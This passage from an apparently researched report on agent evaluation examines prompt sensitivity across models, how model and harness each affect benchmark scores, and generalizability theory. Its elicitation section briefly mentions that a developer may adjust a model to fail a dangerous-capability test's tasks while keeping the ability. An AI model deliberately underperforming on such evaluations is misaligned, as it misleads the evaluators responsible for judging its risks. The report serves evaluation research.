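Neither the starting fraction nor the model determines whether added text raises or lowers the fraction. The two models that went up had started lowest, but added text doesn't always raise low fractions and lower high ones. In the same paper, a different nine-token text raised Qwen1.5-1.8B from 0.51 to 0.98, and a single token that marks the beginning of a text lowered Minerva from 0.33 to almost nothing. The direction can also vary within one model, since another text lowered Qwen1.5-1.8B.

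Vera Zúñiga proposed and withdrew five generalisations of this kind.

- Prose and markup have different effects, and the direction of the difference depends on the model. This failed when Vera Zúñiga added models with middling starting fractions.
- Added text always lowers the fraction. This was true in 18 out of 18 tests on two models, but a further seven models included two exceptions.
- No single text raises the fraction in two models. A larger collection of texts included one that did.
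- Some models can move in both directions and others can't. This failed on a wider range of texts.
- Models trained to follow instructions resist being raised. Eleven of twelve texts fitted this, but the twelfth, the opening lines of a C program, raised one such model from 0.71 to 0.92.

The length of the added text didn't explain the results either. In one model the fraction was 0.95 with no added text, 0.01 with one added token, 1.00 with nine tokens of prose and 0.00 with nine tokens of chat formatting.

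Another attempt relied on the "attention sink", the known tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is. This should push every model the same way. Vera Zúñiga measured the strength of the sink in five models, and it changed in the same direction as the fraction in only two. In a sixth attempt, the prompt selects a token and the model determines whether that token repeats. This failed on one case, and the selected token also depended on the model.

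The starting tokens were random pairs that no real text contains, but the direction of the effect stayed the same in all six models when Vera Zúñiga repeated the test with adjacent tokens from real text. The short context is a bigger problem for applying the result to agent prompts. When the models could see four tokens of running text instead of two, the effect had already shrunk in five of the six.

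Instruction tuning raised one model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 60.5 points, yet left its repetition pattern in the same class. Vera Zúñiga takes this as a sign that the measurement isn't fragile in general, but it also means the measurement can miss the kind of change that users care about most.

The study's main lesson for how to evaluate prompts is that results from two models may not generalise. An effect that was the same in 18 out of 18 tests no longer held as a rule once more models were included.

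### Effects that carry over

Some prompts have similar effects on different models, especially when they state plainly what the model should do. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six commercial models how to quit smoking, in the voices of twelve people of different ages and levels of expertise. Without a system prompt, every model named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Adding a system prompt that required the same core facts for everyone, including the names of these medicines, cut the gap to 10 points or less in all six models.

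The prompt's other effects were less consistent. Answers from Claude Sonnet grew from about 199 words to 350, while those from Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 1,117 to 456. On the questions that didn't involve pregnancy, the average number of core facts (out of seven) rose in five models, though not significantly in one, and fell from 6.1 to 5.5 in Grok 4.3. Part of this fall was intended, because the prompt ruled out methods without good evidence and Grok stopped suggesting that people quit "cold turkey". But Grok also mentioned health risks in 63% of answers, down from 83%, although the prompt explicitly required them.

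Even where the prompt closed the age gap in more than one model, it did so in different ways. Claude Haiku mentioned the medicines more often to all age groups. Grok mentioned them more often to teenagers (up from 55% to 75%) but less often to 40-year-olds (down from 98% to 75%). An evaluation that reported only the gap would count both as successes. Yousefi and colleagues add that equal rates may not be the right goal for minors, for whom guidelines don't recommend these medicines.

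Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, found a similar split between intended effects and overall quality. They gave three small models pairs of statements like those in ANLI, with prompts that emphasised different relations between the statements. A prompt that emphasised contradiction raised the share of real contradictions that each model identified, from 29% to 45% for SmolLM2, from 81% to 97% for Qwen3-4B and from 19% to 45% for Mistral-7B. Overall accuracy fell by 1.8 points in SmolLM2 but rose by 0.6 in Qwen and 8.6 in Mistral, so someone who wanted better accuracy would have had reason to use the prompt only with Mistral. A prompt that emphasised implication had the opposite of its intended effect on Mistral, slightly reducing how often it gave that answer.

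A prompt's effect can carry over to other models even when its wording seems irrelevant to the question. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) put text such as a list of ten animals before an unrelated question, such as whether the model prefers 5 or 7. They ran 12,000 random versions on each model, estimated the effect of every item, and combined items that favoured the same answer. This produced two prompts for each model, which pushed it strongly towards opposite answers. They then tried both prompts on other models. For most pairings of the 16 models, the prompt built to favour an answer still made the second model more likely to give that answer than the opposing prompt did. The results were clearest for animal lists.

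This is evidence of shared responses to wording, but keeping the same order is a low standard. Two prompts with no systematic effect on the new model would keep their order half the time by chance, and the effect can be smaller even when the order is the same.

### Are newer models less sensitive to wording?

The 2026 experiments give only limited evidence that this problem fades as models improve. One might expect it to fade because a model that understands a request well should respond to its meaning and ignore accidents of phrasing.

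Boix-Adsera and Tessler also tested models that reason before answering. Claude Sonnet 5 said it was conscious in all 100 fresh attempts with one list of animals and in none with another. Changing only the typos in an irrelevant story moved GPT-5.6-terra's rate of "yes" on a moral question from 31% to 87%. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched thousands of prompts for extremes and chose questions on which the models' answers weren't already settled. The questions also have no agreed answer, so a model that is easily swayed when asked for its favourite number could still be reliable when asked about refunds.

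Wording also affects scores on actual tasks. In the chess experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% of the puzzles with the one-sentence prompt, and 23.2% when one optimiser added worked examples. None of the six optimisers improved Luna's average. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models are when they invent alien creatures, found that rewording the request changed the models' scores but partly preserved their ranking. It advises against comparing scores, or even rankings, from different wordings.

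Larger models aren't always less sensitive to the prompt. Batorski and colleagues compared the best irrelevant prompts they found with ordinary prompting methods, averaging accuracy over seven benchmarks. Accuracy was about the same for Qwen3.5-0.8B, but for Qwen3.5-27B it was 73% with the irrelevant prompts and 60% with the best ordinary method.

Some of this sensitivity may be an artefact of scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), cited by Batorski and colleagues, argue that rigid answer matching exaggerates the effect of wording. A correct answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong, so a prompt can raise the score just by changing the format. The chess study also gave no credit for a good move in a badly formatted response. This objection matters less for agents, where software has to read the output, because a tool call that the harness can't parse is a real failure. It also can't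 explain the results of the experiments on animal lists, which counted only two permitted answers.

It is still unclear whether sensitivity is falling from one generation of models to the next. Boix-Adsera and Tessler gave the same paraphrases and typos to successive generations of Qwen and OLMo models, but they leave open how sensitivity changes with a model's size and family. Their experiments show that an author can't assume a recent model will treat two versions of an instruction alike.

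### What a prompt evaluation can establish

A prompt is a reasonable unit of analysis when the model stays fixed. If the refund shop tests two policy texts on model A, with the same harness and tasks, it learns which text is better for that agent. Publishing the result as a fact about the texts alone would be misleading, because the shop compared them only on model A.

A hosted model may change while its name stays the same. Chlenski and colleagues measured the effect of deleting each sentence from a prompt, and later repeated the measurement five times. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the five repeats agreed perfectly, but their correlation with the original results from about two months earlier was 0.925. They attribute such differences partly to changes in the model the provider was serving. A prompt evaluation on a hosted model should therefore include the date as well as the model name.

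The other possible conclusion is about the prompt's average effect over a stated set of models. This is useful to anyone who must write one prompt for all of them, such as a company whose customers choose their own model. The average depends on the set, just as a model's average effect depends on the mix of prompts. A prompt like Flash Lite's can have a good average with Flash Lite in the set and a poor one without it.

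Predicting a prompt's effect on a model outside the tested set is harder. The sample size for that prediction is the number of models, however many questions each one answered. Jev's prompt helped all seven models tested. Even if those seven were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a prompt that helps only 65% of all models (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The actual evidence is weaker, because nobody samples models at random and Jev's prompt stands out partly for being the best of seven prompts.

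When the shop moves to model B, a refund policy that plainly tells the agent to get an explicit yes before changing an order should still have some effect. Its author can reasonably expect model B to ask more often with that instruction than without it, and the smoking study is decent evidence for that much. The author can't promise that the agent will ask every time, that the answers will stay the same length, that the share of correct refunds will go up, or that the text that worked better than the alternatives on model A is still the best one. To find out, the shop has to run model B with the old prompt and with a plain alternative. Any rule that must hold whatever the model does belongs in the code of the tools.

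## How much of an agent's score comes from the model, and how much from the harness?

The refund shop has so far changed its prompt and its model but kept its harness. It could also keep model A and replace the harness, which is the software around the model. Several research teams have measured the harness's effect by running the same models in different harnesses. The harness accounts for 88% of the variation in scores in one experiment and 0.3% in another. Both figures are correct. They differ because the experiments compared different models and harnesses, and because each percentage is a share of a different total.

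### Nine scores

The 88% comes from an experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. Three models each ran in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. Every combination of model and harness attempted every task twice.

The minimal harness keeps all earlier steps in the context, describes every tool at length and passes on raw error messages. The improved harness summarises old steps, shows only the relevant tools and retries failed tool calls. The full harness also makes the model review its work at each step, checks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

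| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The paper's headline figure is a harness variance 7.8 times the model variance. The harness variance (18.48) is the average of the variances within the three rows, and the model variance (2.37) is the same average for the columns. Both averages include the interaction, so 7.8 is not the ratio of the two main effects. If we split the variation as we did for the shop's four scores, the harness accounts for 88% of it, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9.5%. The interaction includes some chance variation between runs, though two runs of the same combination never differed by more than one point.

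These shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses are in the table. The researchers picked the three models because their coding scores on a public leaderboard were almost equal (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), and they designed the three harnesses to differ. If Kimi had scored 20 points lower in every harness, the model's share would be 85% and the harness's 14%, even though each change of harness would add exactly as many points as before. If we instead drop the minimal harness, which few companies would ship, the harness's share falls to 71% and the interaction's rises to 25%.

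The paper limits its thesis to long tasks and to leading models of comparable ability. The limit is reasonable, because a company choosing among the best models often faces a close choice, but it also makes the thesis hard to refute. If an experiment found that the model mattered more than the harness, a defender could reply that the models tested weren't comparable. The paper admits that its notion of comparable models is informal and relies on leaderboards whose scores also depend partly on the harness.

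It also reports that the models changed order in six of nine comparisons, each between two models in two harnesses. Six is the maximum possible. Ignoring ties, one model in each pair must win in at least two of the three harnesses, so the pair's order can differ in at most two of its three comparisons, and there are three pairs of models. If three equally good models were ranked at random in each harness, there would be 4.5 reversals on average, and all six would occur about 47% of the time. We should therefore expect about this many reversals from models that hardly differ.

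The gains are better evidence that model and harness interact. Moving from the improved harness to the full one added 9 points for GLM, 5 for GPT and 1.5 for Kimi. The gains were very similar in the two runs, but both runs used the same 100 tasks, so the pattern might not hold on others.

### Who recovers from an error?

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the harness to affect the score more than the model does. A closed-loop system measures its own results and corrects itself, as a heater with a thermostat does. A model by itself is open-loop, because it receives no signal that a tool call has failed unless the harness sends one. The paper names three things that determine whether a long run stays on course, and assigns all of them to the harness.

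- Stability means that the agent doesn't, on average, move away from its goal. If $V(s_t)$ is the distance between the current state and the nearest state consistent with the goal, a run is stable when $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t)$ at every step.
- Context drift is how far the content of the context has moved from the material relevant to the task.
- Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the model receiving a correction.

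On this account, a better model makes fewer errors, but the agent's response to an error doesn't improve until someone improves the harness.

The argument is convincing for control lag, which concerns only what the harness does, but it fails for stability, because the next state depends on the action the model chooses. Suppose our shop's returns tool reports that an item number doesn't exist. One model might look up the order and find the right number, while another repeats the same call until it runs out of steps. The harness is identical, but only the first run is stable. The paper's experiment measured none of the three quantities, so the nine scores can't settle the matter.

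Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Their agents download trade records page by page from a simulated service that produces faults, duplicate records and irrelevant rows of totals. One harness retries failed requests, removes duplicates and submits the result. In the other, the model has the same tools but must do all of this itself. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards submitting all of the right records and no others.

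On the task with duplicates, all seven models scored 1.00 and produced byte-for-byte identical submissions when the harness handled recovery. When the models had to handle it themselves, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.40, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0. So the designers decide which part of the system handles recovery, and a good enough model can do it with little help.

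GPT-4o's failures came from asking for page 0 of the records, when the numbering starts at 1. In 30 repeats of the task, it solved all 14 in which it tried another page number at some point and failed the other 16. The model and harness were the same in every repeat, so the difference came from the model's random choices.

Some of the low scores have less to do with recovery than with submitting an answer. GPT-4o-mini never submitted anything, and on related tasks Llama fetched most of the records and then submitted an empty set. The tasks are also stylised and all of one kind, so although they are enough to refute the claim that recovery always comes from the harness, they can't show how often models recover in ordinary work.

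Wang and colleagues found that both the harness and the model affected scores on their medical tasks. They built a simple harness whose mechanisms they could switch off one at a time. Without summaries of older steps, Qwen3.6-35B ran out of context in 67 of 72 browser episodes, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. In another test, they made a harness send a reminder when the agent finished without filing an answer, which could help only if the model was able to give the right one. The reminder raised Qwen's score on questions about patient histories from 0.42 to 0.51, because Qwen had usually found the right answer but hadn't filed it. With GPT-OSS-120B, in a different harness, the reminder produced four extra answers, all of them wrong.

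### Five models in five harnesses

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a larger share to the model. All five of its models are open-weight, and its five harnesses are ones that people actually use, including Codex and Claude Code. The harnesses kept their own prompts and nearly all their default settings. Wang and colleagues divided up the variation separately for each kind of task:

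| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding facts in long histories | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Browser tasks | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness and its interaction with the model together account for about a quarter of the variation in scores on average. They matter most for long patient histories, which don't fit in one context window, so the harness affects which parts the model reads. On clinical calculation, the best of the 25 combinations scored only 0.16 out of 1, and the choice of harness can't make scores differ much when nearly all agents fail.

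The ratio of harness variance to model variance was below 1 for every kind of task, ranging from 0.18 to 0.64. When Wang and colleagues recalculated it without two of the five models, it rose from 0.18 to 0.82 for clinical calculation and from 0.64 to 1.45 for long histories, where the harness then seemed to matter more than the model. They cite the 7.8 from the coding experiment as another example of how much the ratio depends on what researchers choose to compare.

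Even on a single kind of task, no harness was best for every model. On clinical calculation, Hermes, an open-source agent, scored highest with three of the models, Claude Code with one and Codex with one. But only two of the 20 combinations of model and kind of task had a lead over the runner-up that was clearly too large to be due to chance in which tasks were sampled. In both, the leader was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

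Much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from how often the agent answered at all. For the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared scores on only the questions that every harness had answered. In eight of ten cases, the scores differed by at most 0.06, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. For example, the ZeroClaw harness with Qwen reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation episodes.

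For the refund shop, an unanswered customer is a failure whatever the reason, so each such case counts entirely against the harness. A researcher who wants to know how well a model calculates medical risk scores would want to separate these failures from the model's calculation errors. The time limit also matters, because the gap in answer rates on the calculation tasks would have averaged 0.49 with a 15-minute limit, compared with 0.29 at one hour.

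### 88% or 0.7%

The harness's share of the score is smallest in a test of coding agents. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of their benchmark. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

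| | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues report that the task explains 32% of the variance, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3% and the interaction between model and harness 0.4%. The remaining 65% is unexplained variation within tasks. Someone who reads these figures alongside the coding experiment with nine scores might conclude that the model and the harness both hardly matter.

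But the 88% is a share of the variation among nine average scores, whereas Dan and colleagues divided up the variation among 5,778 single attempts, each of which either solved its task or didn't. Most of that variation comes from some tasks being harder than others and from the same agent succeeding once and failing the next time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes nearly all of it.

We can recalculate the harness's share in the first experiment as a share of the variance of single attempts. The overall success rate is 58%, so that variance is 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.24, or about 2,430 in squared percentage points. The variance of the three harness averages is only 16.7, so the harness's share is 16.7/2,430, or 0.7%. We can also do the reverse for Dan and colleagues' table and calculate shares of the variation among its nine averages.

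| Experiment | Total divided up | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Nine averages | 3% | 88% | 9.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | Single attempts | 0.02% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Nine averages | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, 642 tasks | Single attempts | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

A share of less than 1% can therefore make a large practical difference. Replacing the minimal harness with the full one raised the average success rate from 53% to 63%.

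Differences between benchmarks and tasks also add to the total variance. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which pools several benchmarks, differences between benchmarks account for about 26% of the variance and differences between tasks for another 33%. These differences don't affect a comparison in which every agent attempts the same tasks, so model rankings can be reliable even when the model accounts for a small share of the variance.

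The conversion explains why 88% and 0.3% are so far apart, but even with the same denominator, the harness dominates one experiment and the model dominates the other. This disagreement again comes from the choice of what to compare. In Dan and colleagues' test, Inkling scores about eight points lower than the other two models and accounts for most of the variation. Without it, the model's share of the variation among averages falls from 80% to 33%, and the total variation is so small that much of it may be chance. The three harnesses are also all finished products, and none is a deliberately minimal version of another.

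GLM and Kimi solved at least 95% of the tasks in all three harnesses, so a better harness could add little to their scores. Inkling had more room to improve, and it scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi. The harness also affected token use. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so a buyer who looked only at success rates would miss the main difference between those two harnesses.

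Zhang and colleagues ran three models on customer-support tasks from τ-bench, using the four harnesses that come with it. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance in the scores of single attempts, and the model for 0.8%. For one model, the average score changed by 0.27 between harnesses. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each combination of model and harness had only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a difference of 0.27 amounts to four tasks. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as a rough estimate because the noise is about as large as the differences.

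A variance share therefore describes only the models, harnesses and tasks that someone chose to test. The refund shop should compare the gains from the models and harnesses it can actually get. If it already has a strong model in a crude harness, the harness is probably the better investment, but the shop would not learn this from an experiment with finished products.

### Do better models make the harness matter less?

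Some researchers think better models will settle the dispute. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs from 19 coding agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The agents used eight harnesses and 14 models. The gap between two harnesses was 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. The paper concludes that the harness contributes less with each generation of models.

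The trend is weaker than it looks. The first two gaps compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the third compares OpenHands with a different harness, Sonar. Some gaps between other harnesses in the same data are also wider. With Claude 4 Sonnet, an agent from EPAM solved 76.8% of the tasks, 10.2 points more than SWE-agent did with the same model. With Kimi K2, two harnesses differed by 12 points. Each agent made only one attempt per task, and different teams built and ran the agents at different times.

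Agents with equal scores can also behave differently. The two agents with Claude Opus 4.5 had the same result on 93% of tasks, so on about 35 of the 500 tasks one succeeded and the other failed. Some of these differences must be due to chance, but we can't tell how many because each agent attempted each task only once.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's stronger finding is that changing the model changed scores more than changing the harness did. With SWE-agent as the harness, success ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. We should expect a wide range from models that are generations apart, so this result is consistent with the finding that harnesses mattered more among three models with nearly equal scores.

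There are also large harness gaps with fairly recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, two of the models scored as follows:

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46 | 12 |

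HAL Generalist is a general-purpose harness, while SWE-Agent is made for software work. Switching harnesses changes the score by 34 points with either model, and switching models changes it by 22 points in either harness, so there is no interaction between model and harness in these four scores. The harness accounts for about 70% of the variation, but testing both models in either harness would have shown the same model ahead by the same margin. A large harness effect makes it risky to compare scores from different harnesses, but it doesn't by itself make comparisons within one harness misleading.

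GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in Mehtiyev and Assunção's trend, still scored 8.5 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one in the nine-score experiment. Even the best of those nine scores, 65.5%, is below the 66.6% to 76.8% that the older Claude 4 Sonnet reached in three leaderboard harnesses. The comparison is rough, because the experiment used a sample of 100 tasks and the leaderboard uses all 500, but it suggests that the experiment's harnesses ranged from poor to mediocre. They allowed at most 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per response.

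With a strong model, well-made harnesses for the same kind of work often give similar results, but a crude or unsuitable harness can still lower its score by many points. This explanation fits the evidence and is simpler than a steady decline in the harness's effect. The differences between good harnesses may shrink as models improve, but nobody has tested this by running several generations of models in the same large set of harnesses.

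### When more components lower the score

A harness can include many components, and adding more of them doesn't always help. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on each result. These ranged from a bare model to an agent with all five. Each component is a short block of text in the system prompt, so in this report's terms Liu was mostly varying the prompt. The results still matter for harnesses, because many harnesses add instructions of this kind.

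On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the small model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.233 out of 1 over ten runs with tool use alone, and 0.177 with all five components. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the best combination was tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which got 43% correct, compared with 24% for all five components.

The loss from using the full set was smaller with more capable models. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.441 with the best combination and 0.372 with the full set, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same whatever Liu added. Only the small Llama model's HotpotQA results come from repeated runs.

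Liu reports that the components' effects were mostly additive, since a formula with one fixed contribution per component explained 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. But tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation, and part of that is an artefact, because the tool instructions also told the model how to submit an answer. The fixed contributions of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variation.

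Some components seemed to hurt in one combination and help in another. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 in one run, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. This may be chance, since the agent with all four components averaged only 0.170 over ten runs.

In the nine-score coding experiment, by contrast, the fullest harness was best for all three models. Those agents could lose track of their work over as many as 50 steps, while Liu's had only four. An agent that needs only four steps has little use for a plan or a record of its progress, and instructions to keep them may distract a small model. In Wang and colleagues' longer browser tasks, removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 18 points but left Qwen's unchanged.

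A company can look for harmful components by removing them one at a time. In Liu's maths test, removing the planning instructions from the full agent raised its accuracy from 24% to 42%, and then removing memory raised it to 43%, the best result of all 32 combinations. Adding components one at a time could have reached the same combination, since tool use alone got 22%, adding reflection raised it to 33%, and adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%. Liu warns that building up an agent this way can miss the best combination, and says that it would have stopped at tool use alone on these problems, but the reported scores contradict that second claim. With only 100 questions and one run, the steps from 22% to 33% and from 42% to 43% could easily be noise, so the shop would need to repeat such tests on its own refunds before removing any component.

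## Can the same test rank both models and whole systems?

Suppose the refund shop runs models A and B in three harnesses, on enough tasks that chance has a negligible effect on the results, and records the percentage of refunds each combination handles correctly.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Harness 3 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 40 | 48 | 50 | 62 |
| Model B | 58 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 58 |

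The table clearly ranks the six systems, with A in harness 1 at the top, but it doesn't give a single ranking of the two models because "model A's score" can mean three different things.

- The score in one fixed harness tells the shop which model to buy for a harness it intends to keep. For harness 1 that is A, and for the other two it is B.
- The average over many harnesses is useful to people who don't know which harness the model will run in, such as the publisher of a leaderboard. On this measure B wins by 7 points.
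- The best score in any harness tells us what the model can do for someone who is willing to search for the right harness. Here A wins by 4 points.

### One fixed harness

Comparing models in a single harness takes the fewest resources, but it works only if the harness leaves some decisions to the models. Zhang and colleagues found that the original version of their trade-records benchmark had failed in this way. The harness handled recovery, and Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

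They propose a check that any evaluator can make. The evaluator lists the decisions the benchmark is supposed to test and the decisions the harness actually leaves to the model. If a decision on the first list is missing from the second, the evaluator should either let the model make that decision or present the score as a result about the system.

A harness that leaves every decision to the model still isn't neutral. In Zhang and colleagues' slimmest harness, the model also has to write out the whole cleaned set of records, so a weak model can make the right decisions and still fail at the copying. They tried to separate these abilities with a harness that left the model only one decision, whether to retry or skip after a fault. No model skipped in 120 episodes, so the decision couldn't distinguish between models.

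### The best that any harness draws out

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities try to get the best score a model can reach, a process they call elicitation. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's network is a risk even if it fails in the average harness, because attackers will use whichever harness works.

The techniques include better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, and harnesses in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. An evaluator who skips them could therefore badly underestimate a model.

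METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines for measuring what a model could do with moderate improvements. Someone may steal the model or fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and nobody can reliably predict how much clever prompts and tools will improve its performance. The developer may also have adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

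METR tells evaluators to use the highest-performing harness they have and then sort the remaining failures. Some are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, or a refusal that a little fine-tuning would remove. The evaluator fixes these or counts the run as a success. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and these count as failures if good-faith attempts to fix them on practice tasks don't work. There are also trade-offs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and says it hasn't confirmed by experiment that failures fall neatly into these groups.

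A best score is therefore unusual evidence, because the evaluator observes the system that did best and draws a conclusion about the model. If the evaluator has counted spurious failures as successes, the score may even be higher than any system achieved.

Specialised commercial harnesses don't necessarily get better performance from a model than simple ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex with the two general harnesses METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results, while Triframe makes extra model calls to propose and rate several actions before executing one. The measure was time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude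 Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Claude Code and Codex might do better with some adjustment, and METR expects extra prompting to help moderately. Both products are mostly for people who check in on the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help to a user who didn't exist, and Opus in Claude Code sometimes used up a limited number of queries without printing the results. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, so a shortage of tokens was probably not the problem. Preliminary results also suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so using either one for both models might have put one model at a disadvantage.

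A best score can be too low or too high. It is too low if nobody has tried the right harness. The AI Security Institute warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so the best harness for the last model may not be the best for the next. The score is too high if the evaluator picks the highest of several noisy results. Suppose five harnesses would each solve half of all tasks in the long run, and an evaluator tests each one on a separate sample of 50 tasks. The highest of the five scores will average about 58%. To reduce this error, METR's guidelines have evaluators improve the agent on one set of tasks and score it on another.

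The evaluator also has to decide whose best score matters. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which requires elicitation to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These may require different harnesses, since a criminal group might put months of work into one while an ordinary customer uses the default settings. The evaluator therefore needs to state how much skill, time and computing power was allowed for reaching a best score.

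### Pupils, essays and examiners

Evaluators who want to average scores over harnesses need to know how many harnesses are enough. Schools have a similar problem with examiners. If each pupil writes two essays and three examiners mark them, a pupil's average depends partly on the topics and the examiners. In 1963 Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory, a statistical method for estimating how much each of these affects the scores.

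The school wants to rank the pupils, so they are the object of measurement. Topics and examiners are facets, meaning conditions of the test that could have been different. The school must also decide which other topics and examiners it would have accepted. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* defines this universe of admissible observations as all the observations a decision maker would accept as substitutes for the one in hand. A pupil's universe score is the average over all these observations, which the school has to estimate from a few marks.

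A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay does no harm to the ranking, provided that the same examiners mark every pupil. An examiner who dislikes flowery prose is a bigger problem, because some pupils lose more marks than others and the order may change. So only interactions between pupils and the conditions of the test count as noise in a ranking. Reliability is the signal's share of the total,

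$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of universe scores}}{\text{variance of universe scores} + \text{variance of the noise}}.$$

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. If universe scores and noise are both normally distributed, a test with a reliability of 0.64 puts about 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

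Once researchers have estimated the variances, they can calculate how reliable a different design would be before running it. For example, averaging over twice as many examiners halves the variance from their individual tastes but leaves the variance from the choice of topics unchanged.

### Fit between model and harness

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues apply this theory to agents. Tasks take the place of essay topics, and harnesses take the place of examiners. If the models are the object of measurement, the reliability of a test with $n_T$ tasks and $n_H$ harnesses is

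$$R_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_H} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_T} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_H n_T}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' universe scores. The variance $\sigma_{MH}^2$ comes from the fit between particular models and particular harnesses, and $\sigma_{MT}^2$ comes from models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks. Everything else, including chance, goes into $\sigma_e^2$. A harness's general quality doesn't appear, because a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking.

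If whole systems are the object of measurement, the formula becomes

$$R_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_H^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2 + \sigma_{HT}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n_T}},$$

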